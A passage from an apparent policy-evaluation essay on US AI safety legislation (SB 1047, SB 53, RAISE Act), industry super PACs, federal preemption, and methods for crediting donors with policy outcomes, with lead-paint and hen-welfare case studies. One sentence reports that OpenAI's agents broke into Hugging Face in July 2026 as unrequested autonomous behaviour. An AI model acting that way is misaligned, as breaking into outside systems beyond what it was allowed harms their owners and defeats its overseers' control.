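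He also thought that the campaign had damaged advocates' credibility, because they needed frightening scenarios to justify strict rules for models that did not yet exist. Advocates usually added careful caveats, but these got lost in short meetings and press coverage. After hearing about engineered pathogens, for example, some policymakers thought the danger was more urgent than it was, and they trusted advocates less when studies found that the models of the time gave limited help in making them. Rules of this kind also impose costs immediately, while their benefit is preventing a disaster that might not have happened anyway.

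Leicht doubted that all this work had made comprehensive safety legislation much more likely by 2028. He reasoned that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller harms first, which would get politicians' attention without a campaign. He would have put the effort into government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which attracted less opposition and could advise legislators once the risks were clearer. He acknowledged that his argument is less persuasive if AI might become dangerous suddenly.

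The institutes turned out to be vulnerable too. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its priorities. Leicht had warned that Biden's executive order put the institute at risk, but the change still makes his alternative look less safe than it did in 2024.

### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked several experts to help California develop rules for advanced AI. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their final report, published in June 2025, they favoured greater openness about developers' safety practices, whistleblower protections,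 incident reporting, and outside assessment of models. They also advised lawmakers not to rely on compute alone when deciding which developers to cover.

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it kept only the whistleblower protections from SB 1047 and the plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. In July, after the experts had recommended similar measures, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists its sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047.

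The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The margin was almost the same as for SB 1047, so senators' support had barely changed in a year. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. As passed, it included a ban much like SB 1047's on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble SB 53, and in early 2026 they did.

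| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Close to SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
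| Yearly outside audits | From 2026 | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who work on safety | None of its own |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

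SB 53 revived SB 1047's documentation and reporting duties, but not its ban on release or its shutdown requirement. It goes further than SB 1047 on models that a company uses only internally. SB 1047 would have required developers to send the attorney general a yearly assessment of the harms a model could cause, but only while the model was in, or available for, commercial or public use. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risks from internal use. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists this as one of four main duties.

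SB 53 doesn't address the objections in Newsom's veto message. It still covers only the largest models, regardless of how people use them, and its revenue test exempts small developers from most of its requirements. Newsom's stated reasons therefore can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. A better explanation is that SB 53 imposes lighter duties and followed a report he had commissioned. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

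Audit requirements took longer to return. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Audits reappeared in 2026 in Illinois's SB 315, and by November they were also part of the negotiations in Congress. Their return is evidence against the idea that SB 1047 discredited its own provisions, at least in the case of audits.

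### The industry's political committees

Leicht's prediction of organised opposition soon looked right. In August 2025, eleven months after the veto, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that the network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047.

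Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary of June 2026. Public First, a rival group that supports stricter rules and is funded partly by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent $15 million for him. Bores lost even though his side spent more, so the result is poor evidence that the industry's money decided the race. But other legislators could reasonably conclude that writing an AI safety law would bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

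The defeat also hurt the winners' fundraising. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reported that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after protests by OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

In the November elections, both networks claimed success:

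| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future appears to have done better, with 85% of its candidates elected against 59%, but many of them were in safe seats and would have won without its help. Counting winning candidates therefore has the same weakness as measuring preference attainment for laws. Competitive races are more informative. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning, though it doesn't separate the two industries. Leading the Future itself backed Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in strongly Republican South Carolina. *AI super PACs' biggest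 general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) described her as the AI committees' largest general-election bet.

The campaigns for state AI laws had produced experienced advocates as well as organised opponents. Two of the advocates won seats in the House of Representatives with Public First's support. They were Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who was an architect of Colorado's AI law.

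Democrats won nationally, but many of them campaigned against data centres and the wealth of technology executives, which have little to do with shutdown duties or compute thresholds. The results therefore shouldn't be read as a public verdict on SB 1047. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both AI networks had largely withdrawn from direct support in general elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the industry's change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. That backlash weakened the opposition that Leicht feared, but safety advocates can't claim to have caused it.

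Critics also turned on the people who fund and run safety groups. Politico's articles about Open Philanthropy's fellows and RAND appeared in late 2023, too early for SB 1047 to have caused them, and Senator Cruz's letter the next year concerned the executive order. Other cases were more closely connected to the campaign. In October 2025, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode and him personally, and had asked for messages about SB 53. OpenAI, which was in litigation with Elon Musk, said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. The same month, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Anthropic's later funding of Public First probably made that accusation easier to repeat.

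### Attempts to override state laws

The industry could also persuade the federal government to override state laws, which is called preemption. In the summer of 2025, Republicans tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. None of these measures is a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No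 President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes their legal basis.

White House pressure still had effects in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill with the same 10^26 threshold and many of the same duties as SB 53. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so opposing the White House on AI evidently did not ruin him with Republican voters.

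Congress has moved towards a compromise. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from adding duties on outside audits, risk transparency or incident reporting. The last two are at the core of SB 53.

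After the elections, Trahan proposed reversing that part. Under her outline of 19 November, the federal rules would be a minimum, and states could keep or adopt stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

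Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law on 2 December 2026, when Keith (2026) reported on the debate in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Opponents therefore need far less support to stop a federal law than advocates need to enact one. If industry organised because of SB 1047, that would set back AI safety law most in Congress.

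### What would have happened without SB 1047

The campaign set safety law back only if it made the opposition stronger than it would otherwise have been. Some evidence suggests it did, since Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 and its founders later funded the Leading the Future network. But the model for the network was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily in the 2024 elections, and one of the network's two leaders had been Fairshake's spokesman. AI companies had also lobbied hard against the EU's rules in 2023, before SB 1047 existed.

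Investors had plenty of other reasons to organise by 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted. The RAISE Act passed New York's legislature in June, and the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws on 1 July. Leading the Future launched the following month. Even without SB 1047, investors could have built the same network after those two votes, in time for the 2026 elections. The claim that SB 1047 prompted the network would be much stronger if a founder or an early planning document named the bill as the reason for starting it. On present evidence, SB 1047 probably made the opposition somewhat faster and better connected, but I expect the opposition would have formed without it.

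The opposite claim, that SB 1047 brought later laws forward, is better documented. The veto led directly to the expert report, the report's recommendations appeared in SB 53 within weeks, and SB 53 had the same author as SB 1047 and two of the same sponsors. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom then presented the law as a blueprint for other states, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble it. Each step has a date and a public record, and no one has evidence that good for the threshold in Biden's order.

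That record shows how SB 53 came about, but California might have passed a similar law anyway. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the legislature voted on SB 1047, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, included much the same commitment for the largest developers. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, several of those companies had already accepted its central duty elsewhere, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. Some state would probably have made the promise binding eventually.

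The events of 2026 would have added pressure for legislation even without SB 1047. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident much like the unrequested autonomous behaviour that SB 1047 would have required developers to report. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. This fits Leicht's expectation that smaller harms would change minds without a campaign. But these events can't explain SB 53 or the original RAISE Act, which came earlier. Without SB 1047, comparable transparency laws might have arrived in 2026 or 2027, so the campaign may have brought them forward by a year or two.

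No later law in California or New York includes SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and organised opposition may be part of the reason. But Newsom rejected that ban before Leading the Future existed, and Hochul had it removed from a bill that the New York legislature had passed. Both governors were wary of strict rules for an industry important to their states. A critic who blames the SB 1047 campaign for the ban's absence would have to show that a more patient campaign could have persuaded them.

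## How is a share in a policy turned into a number?

Evaluators mostly use one of three calculations to put a number on a group's part in a policy. Counterfactual impact is the difference the group made, given what everybody else did. A Shapley value divides the credit so that the shares add up to the whole. Years brought forward is how much earlier the policy took effect because of the group. The three can give very different results on the same facts, and none of them measures what a donor's next grant will achieve.

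### Counterfactual impact

The formula is a single subtraction:

counterfactual impact = value of the world with the group − value of the world without it.

Suppose a policy is worth 1. A funder pays a think tank, the think tank persuades an official, and the policy would have failed if any of the three had been missing. Removing any one of them would reduce the value from 1 to 0, so each has a counterfactual impact of 1. Each figure is correct, but together they add up to 3, and the policy is worth only 1.

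Now suppose that two groups were active and the official needed help from only one of them. Each group's counterfactual impact is 0, because the other would have been enough, and the official's is 1. Each group's donor could conclude that the money was wasted, although there would have been no policy without either group. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. Each man's counterfactual impact was 0, because the other would have invented it anyway.

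When nobody knows whether a group was necessary for a policy, an evaluator can multiply the policy's value by the probability that it was. In the partly invented example for the 2023 executive order, Open Philanthropy's gift to RAND had about a 9% chance of having been necessary for the compute threshold, so its expected counterfactual impact is about 9% of the threshold's value. The gift probably made no difference to the threshold, but there is a small chance that the threshold wouldn't have been adopted without it, so the 9% isn't a share of the credit.

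Counterfactual impact is a suitable measure for a donor who takes everyone else's behaviour as fixed and wants to know whether a particular grant was worth making, but not for an annual report in which several donors list the same law.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how people can share what they achieve together. An evaluator lines up the participants in every possible order, records how much each one adds on joining, and takes the average. For a participant *i* among *n* participants, the formula is

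Shapley value of *i* = sum over every set S of the others of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ].

Here v(S) is what the members of S would have achieved by themselves, and |S| is the number of members. The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 6. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the members of S, and no one else, come before *i*.

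When the funder, the think tank and the official are all necessary, whoever joins last completes the policy. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets one third. In the other case, the official gets more than the groups:

| Order of joining | Who completes the policy |
|---|---|
| Official, group A, group B | Group A |
| Official, group B, group A | Group B |
| Group A, official, group B | Official |
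| Group B, official, group A | Official |
| Group A, group B, official | Official |
| Group B, group A, official | Official |

The official completes the policy in four of the six orders, so the official's share is two thirds. Each group gets one sixth. If ten groups had been active and any one of them would have been enough, the official would get ten elevenths and each group less than 1%.

The shares always add up to the policy's full value, and participants who contribute equally get equal shares. The shares don't depend on the order in which participants actually joined, so a donor can't gain credit by waiting for another donor to commit first.

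But the result depends on who counts as a participant. Suppose the policy is an EU law that the Commission, the Parliament and the Council all had to accept. If an evaluator counts them as three participants instead of one, the funder's and the think tank's shares each fall from a third to a fifth. Sempere found the same problem in an invented example about vaccination in an Indian state. A charity that sent reminders got credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the government counted as one participant, and for about 45,000 when it counted as ten organisations. Its cost per vaccination rose from $0.40 to $2.20.

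Shapley values also need more evidence than counterfactual impact does. With ten participants, an evaluator has to estimate what each of 1,024 possible combinations would have achieved, although only one of them happened. Shapley values are best for dividing credit or costs among donors who broadly agree on what happened, for instance when three foundations want to report their part in one law without counting it three times.

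### Years brought forward

Some laws would have come eventually, and a campaign's effect was to bring them in sooner. The simplest formula is

impact = years brought forward × benefit for each year in force.

A campaign's counterfactual impact can be measured by how much sooner a policy takes effect because of it. If SB 1047 brought transparency laws for AI developers forward by two years, the campaign is credited with the benefit of those two years, but not of later years, when a similar law would have been in force anyway.

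The formula assumes that the law brings the same benefit every year and that nobody repeals it. The first assumption is reasonable for a poison that children swallow at a fairly steady rate, but poor for AI, because a reporting duty in 2025 covered much weaker models than the same duty would in 2027. An evaluator can instead estimate the benefit for each year separately. If the law would prevent 10 units of harm in the first year and 50 in the second, two extra years are worth 60 units.

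### What the next grant needs

A funder choosing its next grant needs the marginal effect, which is the difference that the extra money would make:

marginal effect = (chance of the policy with the grant − chance without it) × value of the policy.

Suppose a group spent $2 million and raised the chance of a law from 10% to 50%, or 20 percentage points per million dollars. The group now asks for another $1 million to hire more staff, which would raise the chance to 53%. A donor who relied on the group's record would overestimate the new grant's effect almost sevenfold. A group's record can also lead a donor to underestimate a grant. In the case with two interchangeable groups, each had a counterfactual impact of 0, but if one closes, the next grant to the other may determine whether there is any policy.

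Shapley values can't replace this calculation. Suppose a donor can fund either a report worth 3 units that another donor will pay for anyway, or a report worth 1 unit that nobody else will fund. Splitting credit for the bigger report gives the donor 1.5 units, compared with 1 unit for the smaller one. But the donor adds more value by funding the smaller report, because the bigger one will be written anyway.

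Counterfactual impact can mislead too, when several donors are deciding at once. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. Together they could fund a project worth 15 units, or each could separately fund a project worth 10. If each expects the other to join the shared project, each calculates a counterfactual impact of 15 units for joining and 10 for funding a separate project. Both therefore join, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Shapley values would lead them to the better plan, because they credit each donor with 7.5 units for the shared project and 10 for a separate one. But if Bob has already irrevocably paid for the shared project, Alice adds 15 units by joining him. Funders who can still talk to each other should therefore choose as if they were one donor, and a funder whose partners have already committed should consider what its own money would add.

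Cost estimates should also include what every necessary contributor spends. Sempere describes four parties who each spend $5,000 and are all needed to save one life. Each can truthfully claim to have saved a life for $5,000, but saving another would cost $20,000. Similarly, a philanthropist who pays only for the think tank and treats everyone else's time as free will underestimate the cost of policy work.

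### Lead paint in Malawi

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) is a charity that presses governments to get lead out of paint. It started in Malawi, which had limits on lead in paint but had never enforced them, reportedly because officials didn't know that paint there contained lead. LEEP tested the main brands, found high levels and took the results to the Malawi Bureau of Standards. The Bureau called the results a "wake up call" and began to monitor paint. Its director of testing confirmed that the Bureau had acted because of LEEP's study.

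The main assumptions are in LEEP's documentation for its model, and the costs are from a later account of the results by LEEP (2022).

| Input | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement without LEEP | After 9 years | A guess |
| Enforcement with LEEP | After 1 year, with an 80% chance of happening | The Bureau's statements and first inspections |
| Compliance | 25% in the first year, 50% in the second, then rising to 100% after 15 years | Few paint makers to inspect, and a report of 80% compliance in India within about a year |
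| Children with lead poisoning | 3.4 million | An international study of disease |
| Share of exposure that comes from paint | 20% | A US figure of 70%, heavily marked down |
| LEEP's spending | $80,000 a year for 5 years | Its budget |
| Government spending | $75,000 a year for 8 years | Staff time for inspections |

LEEP divided the 3.4 million children by 18 to get the number who become exposed each year, about 190,000. If a fifth of that exposure comes from paint, about 38,000 children a year are affected. LEEP then compared two scenarios for Malawi, one in which enforcement starts after a year and one in which it starts eight years later, accounting for a growing paint market and for how seldom people repaint their homes. Over 20 years, the difference is about 215,000 children.

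Lead causes disease and early death, and it lowers earnings by damaging children's brains. LEEP measured both harms in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is the loss of a year of healthy life, and LEEP treated 2.8 years of income as equal to one DALY. The total averted was about 43,000 DALYs or their equivalent, four fifths of it from higher earnings. The cost was about $590,000, or about $14 per DALY.

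LEEP also reported how its estimate changes with its assumptions. If LEEP brought enforcement forward by five years instead of eight, the cost would rise to $18. The rise is smaller than one might expect, partly because LEEP counts government spending only for those extra years of enforcement. If paint causes 5% of lead exposure instead of 20%, the cost would be $48. The estimate therefore depends less on the guess about what would have happened without LEEP, which is the hardest part to check, than on paint's share of lead exposure, which researchers could study.

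Counting the government's spending also reduces the need to divide credit. LEEP claims the whole benefit of the eight years, although the Bureau was just as necessary. A Shapley calculation with two necessary parties would give LEEP half. But the $14 includes much of what both of them spent, so it is close to an estimate for their joint effort, and the benefit doesn't have to be split between them.

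A donor can also be very wrong about how much credit LEEP deserves and still make the right choice. If LEEP deserved credit for only a tenth of the benefit, the cost would be $140. If paint also caused only 5% of exposure, the cost would be about $480. That is still below the $836 that LEEP calculated for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, although LEEP warned that the two weren't fully comparable.

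LEEP was assessing its own work, so outside checks are important. Giving What We Can's *Lead Exposure Elimination Project* reports that a repeat study in Malawi found that lead paint's market share had fallen by more than half, which broadly fits the compliance LEEP had assumed. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that evaluates charitable projects, estimated in *Exposure to lead paint in low- and middle-income countries* that doubling the speed at which bans spread across those countries would avert between 150,000 and 5.9 million DALYs over a century. In *Pure Earth*, its review of a grant for other work on lead, GiveWell called its own model substantially less rigorous than those for its top charities and noted that the evidence on harm to humans was observational rather than experimental.

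LEEP has since extended its model to 13 countries and estimated a cost of $4.49 per DALY or equivalent, with a 90% interval from $0.78 to $12.93. It describes the model as mostly predictive because enforcement had not yet begun in most of the countries.

### Pledges on caged hens

Animal charities press food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens. These pledges are not laws, but they raise the same questions about compliance and what would have happened anyway. The best-known estimate of the campaigns' effect is Saulius Šimčikas's 2019 report for Rethink Priorities, *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*. It covers all such campaigns from 2005 to 2018 for egg-laying hens and chickens raised for meat.

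For hens, Šimčikas started with the number that the companies used and removed those he expected to be cage-free without any campaign. This left 240 million to 390 million. He expected companies to keep their promises for 48% to 84% of them, and the effect to last between 4 and 36 years, with an average of 15. The cage-free campaigns had cost $36 million to $84 million. With the middle of each range, and his average for the years, the calculation is

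315 million hens × 0.66 × 15 years ÷ $60 million ≈ 52 years of hen life per dollar.

The number of years was one of the main sources of uncertainty, and other evaluators chose very different figures. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy assumed five years, and Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, used an average of 5.6. Capriati, working for Founders Pledge, examined six randomly chosen campaigns by The Humane League and concluded that the charity had brought its victories forward by only one year on average.

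Much of the gap between the 1-year and 15-year figures comes from asking different questions. Capriati assumed that other charities would have campaigned even without The Humane League. Šimčikas imagined a world without any of the campaigns or the undercover investigations that supported them. Estimates for AI policy need the same distinction between the effect of a single think tank and that of the whole community of researchers and advocates.

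Rethink Priorities warned against using the estimate to predict what an additional dollar would do. The estimate left out the future cost of making companies comply, which one charity put at half of the total effort. If that is right, the figure per dollar should be halved.

The charity Anima International paid for a more recent estimate by Šimčikas, which covers five of the charity's programmes in Poland. He estimated that, on average, they would affect about 32 years of animal life per future dollar. He wrote that evaluators often assume an effect lasting 5 years when 50 would be just as reasonable, and that this choice alone changes the result tenfold.

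One of the programmes campaigned to ban fur farming. Staff put the chance of a ban by the end of 2027 at 35%, and all of the programme's estimated future benefit came from that chance. According to Pressat's *Europe's Largest Fur Producer Bans Farming, Pressuring UK Government Over Imports* (2025), Poland's president signed a ban with an eight-year phase-out on 2 December 2025. Raising the chance from 35% to 100% multiplies the estimated benefit by less than three. The number of years could still change the estimate by a factor of ten, and Šimčikas admitted that the number he chose for the fur ban felt random. The ban's adoption therefore settled one of the less important inputs.

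It did not settle who deserved the credit either. Anima International wrote in its list of achievements that it had "secured" the ban. Humane World for Animals' *Poland’s president signs fur farming ban* points to a cross-party agreement and a damning European Food Safety Authority report from a few weeks earlier.

### Founders Pledge's comparisons

Climate policy is harder to evaluate than paint policy because the most useful climate laws may have most of their effect decades later and in other countries. German subsidies for solar power helped make panels cheap worldwide, though in the 2000s they looked like a very expensive way to cut emissions. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has therefore stopped relying on absolute figures for such grants.

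*How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy* (Ackva, Phelan and colleagues, 2023) divides the path from a grant to lower emissions into four steps. The chance that nobody else would have funded the work might be 20% or 60%, a threefold range. The paper gives at least a tenfold range to each of the other steps: whether the work changes policy, whether the policy has its intended effect at home, and whether it matters globally. Multiplying the four ranges gives an overall uncertainty of about 3,000-fold.

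That figure compares everything going badly with everything going well, and both outcomes are very unlikely if the steps are independent. If each range covers 90% of the possibilities and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the top of the combined 90% range is about 60 times the bottom. This is still far too wide to show whether a grant meets a fixed standard.

Ackva and colleagues deal with this by comparing grants with each other. In their example, one invented organisation lobbies for carbon removal in Europe and another for geothermal energy in the United States. They think money spent on advocacy does 5 to 20 times as much good as money spent on direct work, but they apply the same multiplier to both organisations, so it can't affect which one looks better. The comparison depends only on differences between the two, such as the technology and the likelihood that someone else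 would pay.

When there is no shared unit, such as tonnes of carbon, Founders Pledge compares charities more directly. Its *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* describes a system based on chess ratings, in which the gap between two players' scores predicts how often the stronger one wins. A funder can use this system to rank its options, but not to establish whether the best of them does any good.

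### What AI policy lacks

Each of these estimates starts with a measurable harm. Doctors can test children's blood for lead, farm statistics record how many hens live in cages, and scientists can estimate tonnes of carbon. People can still disagree about which unit to use. When Šimčikas compared two ways of weighing mild pain against intense pain, cage-free campaigns looked more than twice as good as campaigns for meat chickens under one method, and less than a tenth as good under the other. But both calculations concerned conditions that people can observe, unlike an AI catastrophe.

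The evaluators also know roughly what compliance does, since a child can't swallow lead from paint that has none. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how reporting a training run above 10^26 FLOP affects the risk from AI.

Comparison countries help evaluators estimate what would have happened anyway. Rethink Priorities used the share of hens that were already cage-free in various countries in 2013, before most of the pledges. Evaluators of AI laws have few places to compare, and the largest developers sell the same models nearly everywhere. If a company follows the EU's code of practice in all its work, evaluators can no longer use the United States as an example of what happens without the code.

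It is therefore unsurprising that public estimates for AI work are scarce. When Trazzi asked for some in 2025, Michael Dickens knew of only one such effort, a set of models that Sempere had built in 2021. In April 2026, a staff member at Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, reported that he and a colleague had since published an analysis of people who make YouTube videos on AI safety, where evaluators can at least count viewers. Manifund had no other analyses in preparation. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested that it might be useful to estimate what a further million dollars would achieve under stated assumptions.

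The next table does this with invented numbers. A programme costs $10 million and helps to pass a law that makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. The catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. The table shows the cost of averting one expected death, depending on how much the law reduces the risk and what share of that reduction the programme caused.

| Share due to the programme | Law lowers the chance by 1 in 10,000 | Law lowers the chance by 1 in 1 million |
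|---|---|---|
| 100% | $12.50 | $1,250 |
| 10% | $125 | $12,500 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $125,000 |

A tenfold change in the share changes the cost tenfold, as it did for lead paint. Whether this matters depends on the law's effect. In the middle column, even with a share of 1%, the programme would be far cheaper than the invented chlorination example, which costs nearly $15,000 per death averted. In the right-hand column, it would be slightly cheaper than chlorination with a share of 10% and about eight times as expensive with a share of 1%. Nobody can say which column is closer to the truth, or rule out a law that raises the risk, so a donor could not choose between AI policy and clean water by estimating the share more precisely.

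Estimating how much each grant would raise a law's chance of passing could help a donor choose between two AI groups that want the same law. If a further million dollars would raise that chance by two percentage points at one group and by half a point at the other, the first grant would do four times as much good, as long as the law does more good than harm. If the groups want different laws, the donor also needs to know how much each law would lower the risk.

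## What is an adopted policy worth if it can be repealed?

A grant that helps pass a law achieves little if the next government repeals the law before anyone needs it. A policy is durable if it stays in force and keeps its effect after adoption. The compute threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order lasted 448 days, but some of what his administration built around it is still in use.

### The end of Executive Order 14110

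President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Some papers, including Ansari's, wrongly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. Trump himself named 14148 in a White House letter to the Speaker of the House that March. In 14179, he told officials to write a plan for American dominance in AI, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*.

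Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, by his own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The revoking order opens with complaints about diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy, and mentions AI only in its list of revoked orders. The revocation is therefore poor evidence of what Trump's advisers thought of compute thresholds. But it was deliberate, since the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order.

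By then the Commerce Department had only partly implemented the reporting requirement. Biden's White House announced in January 2024 that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, including on their safety tests. It did not publish the companies' answers, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Trump took office.

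Few models can have qualified in that time. xAI's Grok 3, one of the first models that outside researchers believe passed the threshold, came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. The duty also covered training plans, so developers may have reported such models before release.

### What outlasted the order

Revoking an executive order doesn't by itself undo the actions agencies have taken under it. Trump told two of his policy directors to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

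The threshold survived in other texts. It had already spread to California's SB 1047, and from there to SB 53. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, also uses it. Early adoption can therefore have a lasting benefit if other texts copy a policy before its repeal, but a donor who claims credit for those copies still has to show that the original would not have been adopted without a funded group.

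The US AI Safety Institute is a more substantial example of what outlasted Biden's order. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) just after he signed the order, to test advanced models and write guidance on testing. The order had not created the institute, so repealing the order didn't abolish it. When the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it told the staff to concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign models. The new mandate still included much of the technical work that safety groups had wanted.

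Testing before release also continued. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced agreements in early 2026 for the centre to test developers' models. The centre also adopted a format from the EvalEval Coalition, a research group, for recording test results. Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 in 2026, but that grant paid for a public dashboard of results, not for the format, so Founders Pledge can't count the adoption as its own success.

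The centre's position then got worse. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its assessments of models, which De Mooy dates to June, when the administration reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports. By November it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent head.

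Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had informally asked the centre's staff to report to one of its own offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a similar account from The Information, in which a White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Critics fear the White House could now alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think the centre might gain influence and money.

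The institute still existed in late 2026, but neither Congress nor the public could learn what its tests had found. Whether an evaluator would count it as a lasting success depends on whether they look only at its survival or also at access to its findings. The definition of durability includes keeping a policy's effect, so access is the better measure for a donor who paid for work on independent testing. For a donor who cared only that somebody in government tested the models, the institute may still be doing most of what was hoped.

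### Chip export controls

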